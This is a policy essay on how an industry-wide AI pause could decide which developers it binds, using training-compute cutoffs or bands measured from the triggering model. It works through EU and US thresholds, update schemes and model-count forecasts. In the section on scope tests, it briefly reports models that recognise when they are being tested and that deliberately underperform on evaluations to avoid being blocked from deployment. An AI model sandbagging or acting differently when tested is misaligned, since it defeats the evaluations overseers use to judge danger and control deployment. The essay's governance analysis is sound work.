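# Using training compute to decide which AI developers an industry-wide pause binds

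## What a triggered pause is and what training compute measures

A triggered pause is a rule that requires AI developers to stop specified work when another developer finds that its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Suppose a laboratory reports that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, which crosses a threshold that a regulator set in advance. The laboratory stops training, and so must its rivals at the frontier, the small group of developers with the most capable models. The regulator has a few days to tell each company in the industry whether it belongs to that group. The largest developers will be easy to classify, but a company that trained a somewhat smaller model last spring, or has a very large model half finished, will be harder. One way to classify them is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used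 to train a model.

One developer has already paused in this way, but its rivals did not stop too. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on AI risk, reports that in 2026 OpenAI found its model Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that a pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

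Pausing alone could set a company back further in the future than it would today. 80,000 Hours reasons that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor had AI systems that could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies might do several months' worth of research in that time. Nobody knows whether research would speed up that much, but the weaker worry, that a company would lose ground by pausing alone, is widespread inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a public statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

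### Trigger, scope test and content

Anyone drafting a triggered pause must settle three things. The trigger is the event that starts the pause, here a finding that one model (the triggering model) has crossed a capability threshold. The scope test determines which other developers the pause binds. The content is the work those developers must stop, which might be starting new training runs above some size, using a finished model for internal research, or releasing a model to the public.

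A legislature can choose each of these separately. It could pair a trigger based on hacking ability with a scope test based on compute, revenue, or a list of company names, and it could halt all large training runs or only those that seem likely to produce the same ability. Compute can also be used outside the scope test. 80,000 Hours discusses it as a speed limit, a ceiling on the computing power that any company may use to train a single model, which governments would raise slowly. That ceiling would apply to every company all the time, whereas the compute figure in a scope test has no effect until some developer's model crosses the trigger threshold, at which point it determines which developers must stop.

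Applying the capability threshold to every rival would be the most direct scope test, and with unlimited time it might be the best. But it would require comparable tests on every other developer's models within days, whereas the trigger rests on tests of one model, which its developer has already run. The other developers would also have an incentive for their models to score badly. The tests are unreliable even without that incentive. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when a high score would keep them from deployment. In an essay that Common Dreams summarised, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argued that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably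 determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, the trigger is unreliable too, but that is still a reason to base the scope test on a quantity that a regulator can look up without testing anything.

A developer that must pause alone has a strong reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. If its report also pauses its competitors, it falls less far behind by being honest. But it could also use a report to hold competitors back, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company confirm the finding before the pause extends to anyone else.

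### Where the idea comes from

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the scheme in five steps. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work. Developers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. They resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

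Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the other developers stop. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, several developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

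Only the legal version of the pause needs a full test of which developers it covers. An agreement binds its signatories and an auditor's contract binds the auditor's clients, so membership determines who must stop, but a developer can escape by not joining. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as another obstacle, since competitors who agree to halt production can look much like a cartel. A statute that orders the pause would largely avoid both problems, but its drafters would have to define the group themselves, because the companies in it would not have volunteered.

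### What is proposed now

Three proposals dominated the American debate at the end of 2026. As their backers and the press describe them, none contains a triggered pause.

The most detailed proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and "pacing the frontier". Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build better ones. Under the fifth principle, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises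 it, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting its requirements. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute.

Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reports that Amodei addresses the principles to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier of capability. A regulator would still have to decide how near the frontier a company must be to be covered. This vagueness would do less harm in his scheme than in a triggered pause, because the agency would block each model for what that model can do. A company whose model had not reached the threshold could continue its work while a rival's model was blocked.

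Amodei rejects pausing outright as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason depends on who joins the pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes it as an objection to an American pause without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included all the relevant parties. The other two reasons would count against a pause of any scope.

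Anthropic has not turned the pacing idea into legislative text either. In October, after a draft federal bill from the company leaked, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that some ideas, including those in the first pacing essay, were so new that the company was still working out if or how to turn them into policy language. His statement appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Hot Air repeats a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. The claim deserves some caution because it is second-hand and the site is openly hostile to Amodei. If it is accurate, the company's lobbyists used a compute figure to define who counts as frontier, even though its chief executive prefers capability thresholds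 for deciding what to block.

In an essay published the same week, Altman and Brockman propose evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other evaluations. They want the standards to be shared so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and they close with a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make". They do not define a frontier lab or say who would enforce the commitment. Perplexity could in principle also be used to decide which developers a pause binds, and it has the advantage of measuring the finished model. However, values from different developers are comparable only if everyone measures on the same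 text in the same way, and a regulator would need access to each model to check them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and halt advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. On that description, the law itself would start the pause, without a developer having to find anything first. The bill would still need to define which development counts as advanced, and Common Dreams reports no figure or capability level for doing so.

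Researchers outside the companies have begun to work out the details. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. An American rule would therefore not directly bind a Chinese laboratory. Hot Air treats this as fatal to Amodei's plan. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log all their computing work and reduce the share used for research on new capabilities, in their example from 66% to 20%. Only their appendix addresses how to limit such a scheme to frontier companies.

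No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to contain a triggered pause. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act use compute figures to decide which developers or models carry extra duties, mostly to assess and report risks. The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power does not extend to the provider's rivals. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, though he thought this could change once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it, but he also argued, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments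 is enough to put the public at risk. In July, the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories made the broader claim that the world has no technical or governance tools for deliberately pacing progress across the whole frontier.

### What training compute measures

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer uses to train a model. The similar-looking FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed.

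Training has two broad stages. Pretraining comes first and is usually long. In it, the model learns to predict very large amounts of general data. Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks.

For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate. Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

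C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

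Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The run would take about 35 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. With 20,000 chips, it would take half as long, but the training compute would stay the same.

The formula is an approximation. It leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows when the model reads long documents. Tokens count each time the model processes them, so two passes over the same data double D. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, P means the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token therefore comes out at the same 1.2 × 10^25. Post-training adds more compute, and reinforcement learning does not fit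 the formula neatly, because much of the computation goes into generating the model's own attempts. How much of that compute belongs in an official figure depends on the counting rules.

People usually compare training runs in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Hot Air puts today's frontier models at 10^27, two orders of magnitude above 10^25. The model in the example would reach 10^27 with ten times the parameters and a little over eight times the tokens. An error of 20% hardly matters on this scale, except to a developer close to a legal threshold.

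Training compute measures how much computation went into training a model. Two developers can use the same amount and end up with models of different ability if one has better data or methods. 80,000 Hours compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works only until engineers build a more efficient engine. Compute is still appealing for deciding which developers a pause binds, because the figure is available before anyone has tested the model and a developer can estimate it before the training run begins.

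### Four demands on a scope test

A scope test should cover the developers whose models are about as capable as the triggering model and spare everyone else. Any such developer it misses can keep working while the others are paused, and may be close to the same dangerous capability. A university group or start-up with a much weaker model adds little to the danger, and an order to stop could put the start-up out of business.

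These two demands conflict whenever the measure is imperfect, because a broader rule covers more developers that should be bound and more that should not. How to balance them depends partly on what the pause stops. If it stops only the largest new training runs, a start-up included by mistake may lose nothing, because it had no such run planned.

The regulator must also decide quickly which developers the pause binds. In the opening case it had days, and a test that needs months of evaluation or litigation would give unbound rivals the lead the pause is meant to prevent. This favours using figures that developers have already filed by the time a threshold finding arrives.

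Last, the test should be hard to manipulate. Developers plan training runs months ahead and will know the rule when they do. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model above could train it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The run would use 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would probably be only slightly weaker, and the developer could keep working through the pause.

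## Fixed cutoffs in law: 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The European Union's AI Act sets a cutoff of 10^25 floating-point operations, and American rules use 10^26. Legislators chose these numbers for other duties, but anyone drafting a rule on which developers a pause binds would probably start with them, because large developers already have to count their operations against them.

### The rules

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the Act's definition of these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The cutoff is therefore a proxy for being at the frontier,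 which is close to what a scope test for a pause has to establish. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also add models below the cutoff, and its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists the number of users and access to tools among the criteria.

The American cutoff of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes it as the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order by requiring developers above the cutoff to report their current and planned training, their safety measures and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make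 a model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order when he took office, before the department had finished the rule, but two states have since written the 10^26 cutoff into statute.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same scope. It does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

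Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 proposes a federal rule that uses the European cutoff (Anthropic, 2026). The rule would cover developers of models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP, if those developers also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The sample legislation that Hot Air attributed to Anthropic also uses 10^25, so that second-hand claim is consistent with Anthropic's published proposal.

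| Rule | Cutoff (training operations) | What a developer above it must do | Money condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; ensure cybersecurity | None | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Report on training and safety tests to the federal government | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
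| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish a transparency report on the model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Publish a transparency report; large developers have further duties | Revenue of $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
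| Anthropic's federal proposal | More than 10^25 | Test for four catastrophic risks; publish the results; engage an outside evaluator; maintain a security programme | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion, for any duty at all | Proposal |

Some of the legal wording would work well in a pause. California's law refers to having begun to train a model, which appears to cover a company as soon as it starts a run that will pass the cutoff. A pause with the same wording would bind a developer halfway through training a very large model, whereas a rule limited to released models would not.

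The revenue conditions would suit a pause badly, because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's next model might be. They make more sense in a law that requires reports, since revenue is a fair indication of whether a company can afford to write them. A laboratory that has raised several billion dollars from investors and sells nothing can train a model as large as anyone's, yet it would escape the heavier duties in California. Anthropic's alternative condition on research spending would close that gap.

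New York's RAISE Act originally used a test that would have suited a pause better, because it measured what a company had spent on training compute rather than its revenue. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal news site, the act as first signed defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Fines of that size may be enough to get a company to publish a report, but a company with $500 million in revenue could pay one and keep training through a pause. A drafter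 who borrowed the scope of these laws would therefore need to write new penalties.

### Why one number is ten times the other

The EU's drafters aimed their threshold of 10^25 operations at the leading models already in use, while the American drafters aimed theirs, 10^26, at the next generation, whose abilities nobody had yet tested. When EU negotiators reached their final agreement in December 2023, the largest models had used about 10^25 operations or somewhat more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models above 10^25. It puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute of GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and it counts no known model above 10^26.

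The gap was also one of cost. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the price of reaching each number in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips, which perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low precision, with 40% of that speed in practice and a price of $2 per chip-hour:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $69 million

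Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed attempts, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10 million for 10^25. He wrote that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run by then, but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than its drafters expected.

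### What growth has done to both numbers

The compute used to train notable AI models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to figures that Erben and colleagues take from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so they would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations at most about a year and a half after the European threshold of 10^25. Any fixed threshold covers nobody at first, then only the leading developers, and about a year and a half after they pass it, also developers who use a tenth as much compute as the leaders.

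Both cutoffs are now well below the compute used to train leading models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published after Trump revoked the executive order, still reported no known model above 10^26. Two years of growth at the historical rate would multiply the largest runs by 16 to 25, which is about enough to reach Hot Air's figure of 10^27 for today's leading models. That figure is rough, and leading developers seldom publish their own. If it is right, a company can pass even the American cutoff with a tenth of a leading model's training compute.

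Erben and colleagues report that in July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to hold 100,000 H100 chips. They put each chip's peak at nearly 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, and say that training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A training run on it would pass 10^25 operations in just under three days and 10^26 in 29 days. Companies have built larger clusters since.

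The number of models now above 10^25 is less certain. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to forecast the total for dates up to August 2026, and their forecasts ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the cutoff in the coming months. Clark's prediction seems to have been right.

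### The case for a fixed number

A fixed cutoff lets a developer know before training begins whether a later pause would bind it. Erben and colleagues describe the stages of a typical large run. A company plans its infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, settles the model's design 1 to 3 months ahead, and runs small trial versions in the last few weeks. When it commits its chips, between two weeks and a few days before the start, it can predict the final compute with high confidence and compare that prediction with the cutoff. It can then set money aside, warn its investors, or choose a smaller run. If the cutoff depended on a rival's model, the company could learn whether a pause would bind it only after the rival had reported a dangerous capability, perhaps in the middle of the company's own run.

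A regulator can also apply a fixed cutoff, such as 10^26 operations, without information about any other company. This matters because leading developers treat details of their training as trade secrets. A company can challenge the regulator's decision in court without asking to see a competitor's files. No company can move a fixed cutoff by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could release information strategically to raise or lower a threshold tied to the largest known run.

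A cutoff fixed in law is the same whichever company triggers the pause. A regulator who could choose the cutoff after the finding might be pressured to exempt a favoured company or bind a disliked one. Legislators who set it years in advance cannot know which companies will be near it.

A fixed cutoff also lets regulators act quickly, at least in Europe. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the cutoff or will do so. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the Act's preamble expects providers to know this before a model is complete, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. If providers comply, the Commission will already have a list of every developer above 10^25 when a threshold finding arrives. Erben and colleagues propose that developers file three to four weeks before training, again when the run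 ends, and once more when the model is final. A regulator with those filings could tell developers within hours whether a pause applied to them.

The obvious weakness of a fixed cutoff is that developers can train just below it, as in the example of the run cut to 16 trillion tokens. This matters less as the frontier moves further above the cutoff. In 2023, when leading models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a company could stay under 10^25 by giving up only half its compute. With leading models at 10^27, it would have to give up 99%, and no serious competitor would do that to avoid a pause that might never come. Serious competitors would therefore find an old, low cutoff hard to evade, unless better methods let them reach the same capability with far less compute. Such a cutoff errs mostly by binding developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

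### The case against it

Those mistakes become more common every year, because cheaper chips and larger clusters put a run of 10^25 operations within reach of university consortia, mid-sized companies and start-ups. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU cutoff because, as it stood in 2025, it would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They worried that assessing these models would strain the regulator's limited staff and that the duties could weigh heavily on research institutions and smaller developers.

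The first of these problems would be smaller in a triggered pause, since a regulator does not have to evaluate a model before ordering its developer to stop. The second would be much larger, because a pause could completely stop the work of a start-up covered by mistake. Under the AI Act, such a start-up has to write reports and run tests, and it may be able to get out of these duties by arguing its case.

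Fixed cutoffs also keep counting old models. A model's training compute never falls, so a developer that passed 10^25 operations in 2023 would still be above the cutoff in 2030, even if it had long since stopped competing and switched to small, cheap models. A drafter could avoid this by counting only models trained in, say, the past two years. None of the rules in the table appears to set such a limit.

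A single cutoff can also be too high to cover some dangerous models. Executive Order 14110 set its cutoff for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, models trained on data from biology or chemistry can be dangerous at a small fraction of the compute of a language model. If a finding about pathogen design triggered a pause, a cutoff of 10^26 would bind a company whose large model writes software but not a laboratory whose small model designs proteins. A separate cutoff for each kind of trigger would fix this, but a set of cutoffs is harder to write and defend than one number.

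Using several cutoffs could also help with the growth problem. The same article describes tiered American proposals. One of them, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would require developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of higher-compute models to get a permit. A law on triggered pauses could likewise require developers above 10^25 to file their compute figures, where a mistake would do little harm, and order only those above some higher line to stop. The higher line would still go out of date, but the regulator would have the data needed to move it.

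### Updating the number

Supporters of absolute cutoffs reply that a regulator can raise them. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission is to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. It would do this through a delegated act, which changes parts of an existing law without a new legislative process. Pinsent Masons reads the provision as a statutory duty, which would mean the Commission could not properly leave the threshold unchanged indefinitely. The Commission said in 2024 that it could adjust the threshold or add others.

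Erben and colleagues recommended raising the cutoff to 10^26. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. A scope test is also meant to identify the leading group, so their advice on updating the cutoff is more relevant here than advice for a rule meant to cover all models above a certain level of danger.

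Erben and colleagues considered three methods for updating the threshold. The first ties it to the frontier by a formula, for example one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. The threshold then keeps pace automatically, but developers cannot plan around it. The second is a review at fixed dates, in consultation with industry and technical experts, though companies might time their training runs to fall before a change. The third has a permanent expert body watch the field and change the threshold when it sees fit. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this one, because such a body would build up the expertise to notice when compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability. In their summary, they add a review twice a year, which could run alongside the expert body's work.

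Reviewers would examine how many models the current threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. Because training compute doubles roughly every six months, they would also have to choose a threshold that will still suit the models that exist by the next review. Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that a company planning a training run of two to six months has some warning. They would allow changes between reviews only in an emergency.

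A regulator who relied on the growth rate alone could overshoot. If the Commission had adopted 10^26 in the middle of 2025 and then raised it four- to five-fold a year, the threshold would now be close to 10^27, the level that Hot Air gives for the leading models. If the compute used for those models had grown slightly more slowly, the rule would have covered no one. That is a good reason to begin each review with existing models, as the study suggests, and to treat the trend as a guide.

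The Commission appears not to have changed the 10^25 threshold, despite requests to raise it. In July 2025, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted it raised, to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not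 committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force in July, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged, and the Commission's page on Article 51 still gives 10^25.

The regulator has the power to change the number, expert advice to do it and the support of two large member states, yet it has apparently left the number alone for well over a year. A cutoff that decided who must stop work would probably be even harder to change, because raising it would let particular companies carry on while their competitors stood idle, and each company near the cutoff would know exactly what the change was worth to it. The French and German governments' reason for wanting a higher number, relief for their own firms, might also be used to argue for raising a pause cutoff.

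American law makes the cutoffs slower to update. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes, which legislators would have to pass. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust its scope by regulation. Legislators removed that power and other provisions to meet opponents' objections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against too much discretion. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on FLOP.

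Even if the cutoff were updated on time every year, it would be up to four or five times too low by the end of the year, and a threshold finding could come at any point during that year. More frequent updates would shrink the error but take away some of the advance notice that makes a fixed number attractive. If the cutoff changed every six months, a developer starting a five-month training run on a random day would have about a five-in-six chance of the cutoff changing before the run ended.

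## Bands measured from the triggering model

A relative band has no fixed number to go out of date, because the triggering model sets the line. Call that model's training compute C*, and let k be the band width, a factor that the legislature chooses in advance. The pause binds every developer whose largest model used at least this many operations:

C* ÷ k

If the triggering model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and k is 10, the band starts at 3 × 10^25. The band has no upper limit, because a developer that has used more compute than the triggering model took is, if anything, more likely to have the same dangerous capability.

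A band measured from the triggering model adjusts to growth in training compute without periodic reviews, and it is harder to evade than a fixed cutoff. A company can keep a training run just under a fixed cutoff, but it cannot know which rival's model will trigger a pause or how much compute that model will have used. Companies that are not trying to evade the rule face the same uncertainty.

The line could also depend on the largest training run completed so far, regardless of which model triggers the pause. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call this a "frontier-connected" threshold. In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months, and extra reporting duties apply to any model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth as large.

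When the triggering model is also the largest, the two methods give the same line. Otherwise C* is less than the largest run's compute, and a band measured from it extends to lower levels of compute. If the triggering model used a third of the largest run's compute, a band with k = 10 covers every developer down to a thirtieth of the largest run's compute. So for the same k, measuring from the triggering model binds at least as many developers as measuring from the largest run, and often more.

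### What the drafter has to choose

The value of k determines how far behind the triggering model a developer can be and still have to stop. A k of 3 binds only developers that are close in compute, and may miss a rival that gets similar results from much less. A k of 100 would catch almost all such rivals, along with companies whose largest runs are about three years behind at the historical rate of compute growth. The right value depends on how much developers differ in the results they get from the same compute.

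The drafter must also fix a snapshot date, the day on which the regulator compares developers. The obvious choice is the day of the threshold finding, though this could widen the band because a developer may discover a capability long after training the model. If the triggering model were a year old and training compute had grown at its historical rate, a band with k = 10 would extend down to runs that used 1/40 to 1/50 as much compute as the newest leading runs. The regulator could instead compare developers as they stood when the triggering model finished training. That would keep the band narrow, but it would exempt a company that had caught up since then, even though a pause is supposed to stop current work.

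Some developers will cross the line after the snapshot. Suppose the line is at 3 × 10^25 operations and a company's largest model used 2 × 10^25. If the regulator checks only once, the company can train a model with 10^26 operations while its rivals are paused. The rule could instead bind any developer that passes the line during the pause. The line would then act as a temporary limit on training for everyone outside the band.

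The regulator also needs a rule for training runs in progress. Suppose the pause binds companies above 3 × 10^25 operations, and on the day of the finding a company has completed 2 × 10^25 operations of a run planned for 2 × 10^26. The pause does not bind the company if the regulator counts the operations so far, but does if it counts the planned total. The planned total better indicates what the company will soon have. However, the company could announce a smaller plan as soon as it heard of the finding, so the regulator would need to use a figure the company filed before the run began.

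### How many models fall inside a band

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover up to 2028. They did so by estimating the industry's total compute and dividing it among models of different sizes. Their data are 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database probably still lacked some of that year's models. The method has five steps:

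1. They project the total compute available for AI work, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This is a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute, 6.3-fold a year, and a forecast by Romeo Dean of 3.4-fold, based on chip supply and data-centre construction. Dean's figure gets three times the weight.
2. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
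3. They set the size of the largest model by drawing its share of the year's training compute from a range of 5% to 50%.
4. They divide the training compute among size ranges, following a pattern that was fairly stable from 2017 to 2023. Each range gets about ten times as much compute as the range one order of magnitude below it, so about 90% goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest.
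5. They fill each range with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, and count the models. They repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. One order of magnitude corresponds to k = 10, half an order to k ≈ 3, and one and a half orders to k ≈ 32.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
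|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, all years to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, all years to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude of the largest, new that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within 1.5 orders, new that year | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

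The counts above the fixed cutoffs rise faster each year, while the counts inside the bands stay nearly level. Part of the difference arises because Kumar and Manning include models from earlier years in the first two rows but only each year's new models in the other three. But the number of new models above 10^25 also rises in the median forecast, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028.

The level counts follow largely from the assumptions. About 90% of training compute goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest, and a typical model in that range uses about 0.32 times as much compute as the largest. If the largest model takes a share s of all training compute, then:

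number of models within one order of magnitude ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.32 × s)

Total compute has dropped out of the formula, so the number of models in the band depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on growth in its computing power. The band holds about 6 models if the largest run takes half of all training compute, and about 56 if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning draw s from the same range in every forecast year, so their medians could hardly have shown a trend.

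The historical record gives the forecast some independent support. For 2020 to 2023, the database lists 7, 19, 16 and 11 new models within one order of magnitude of the largest. These counts vary almost threefold but show no clear trend. A legislature could reasonably expect a band to cover a similar number of models each year, though the number would fall if a few companies pulled far ahead of the rest.

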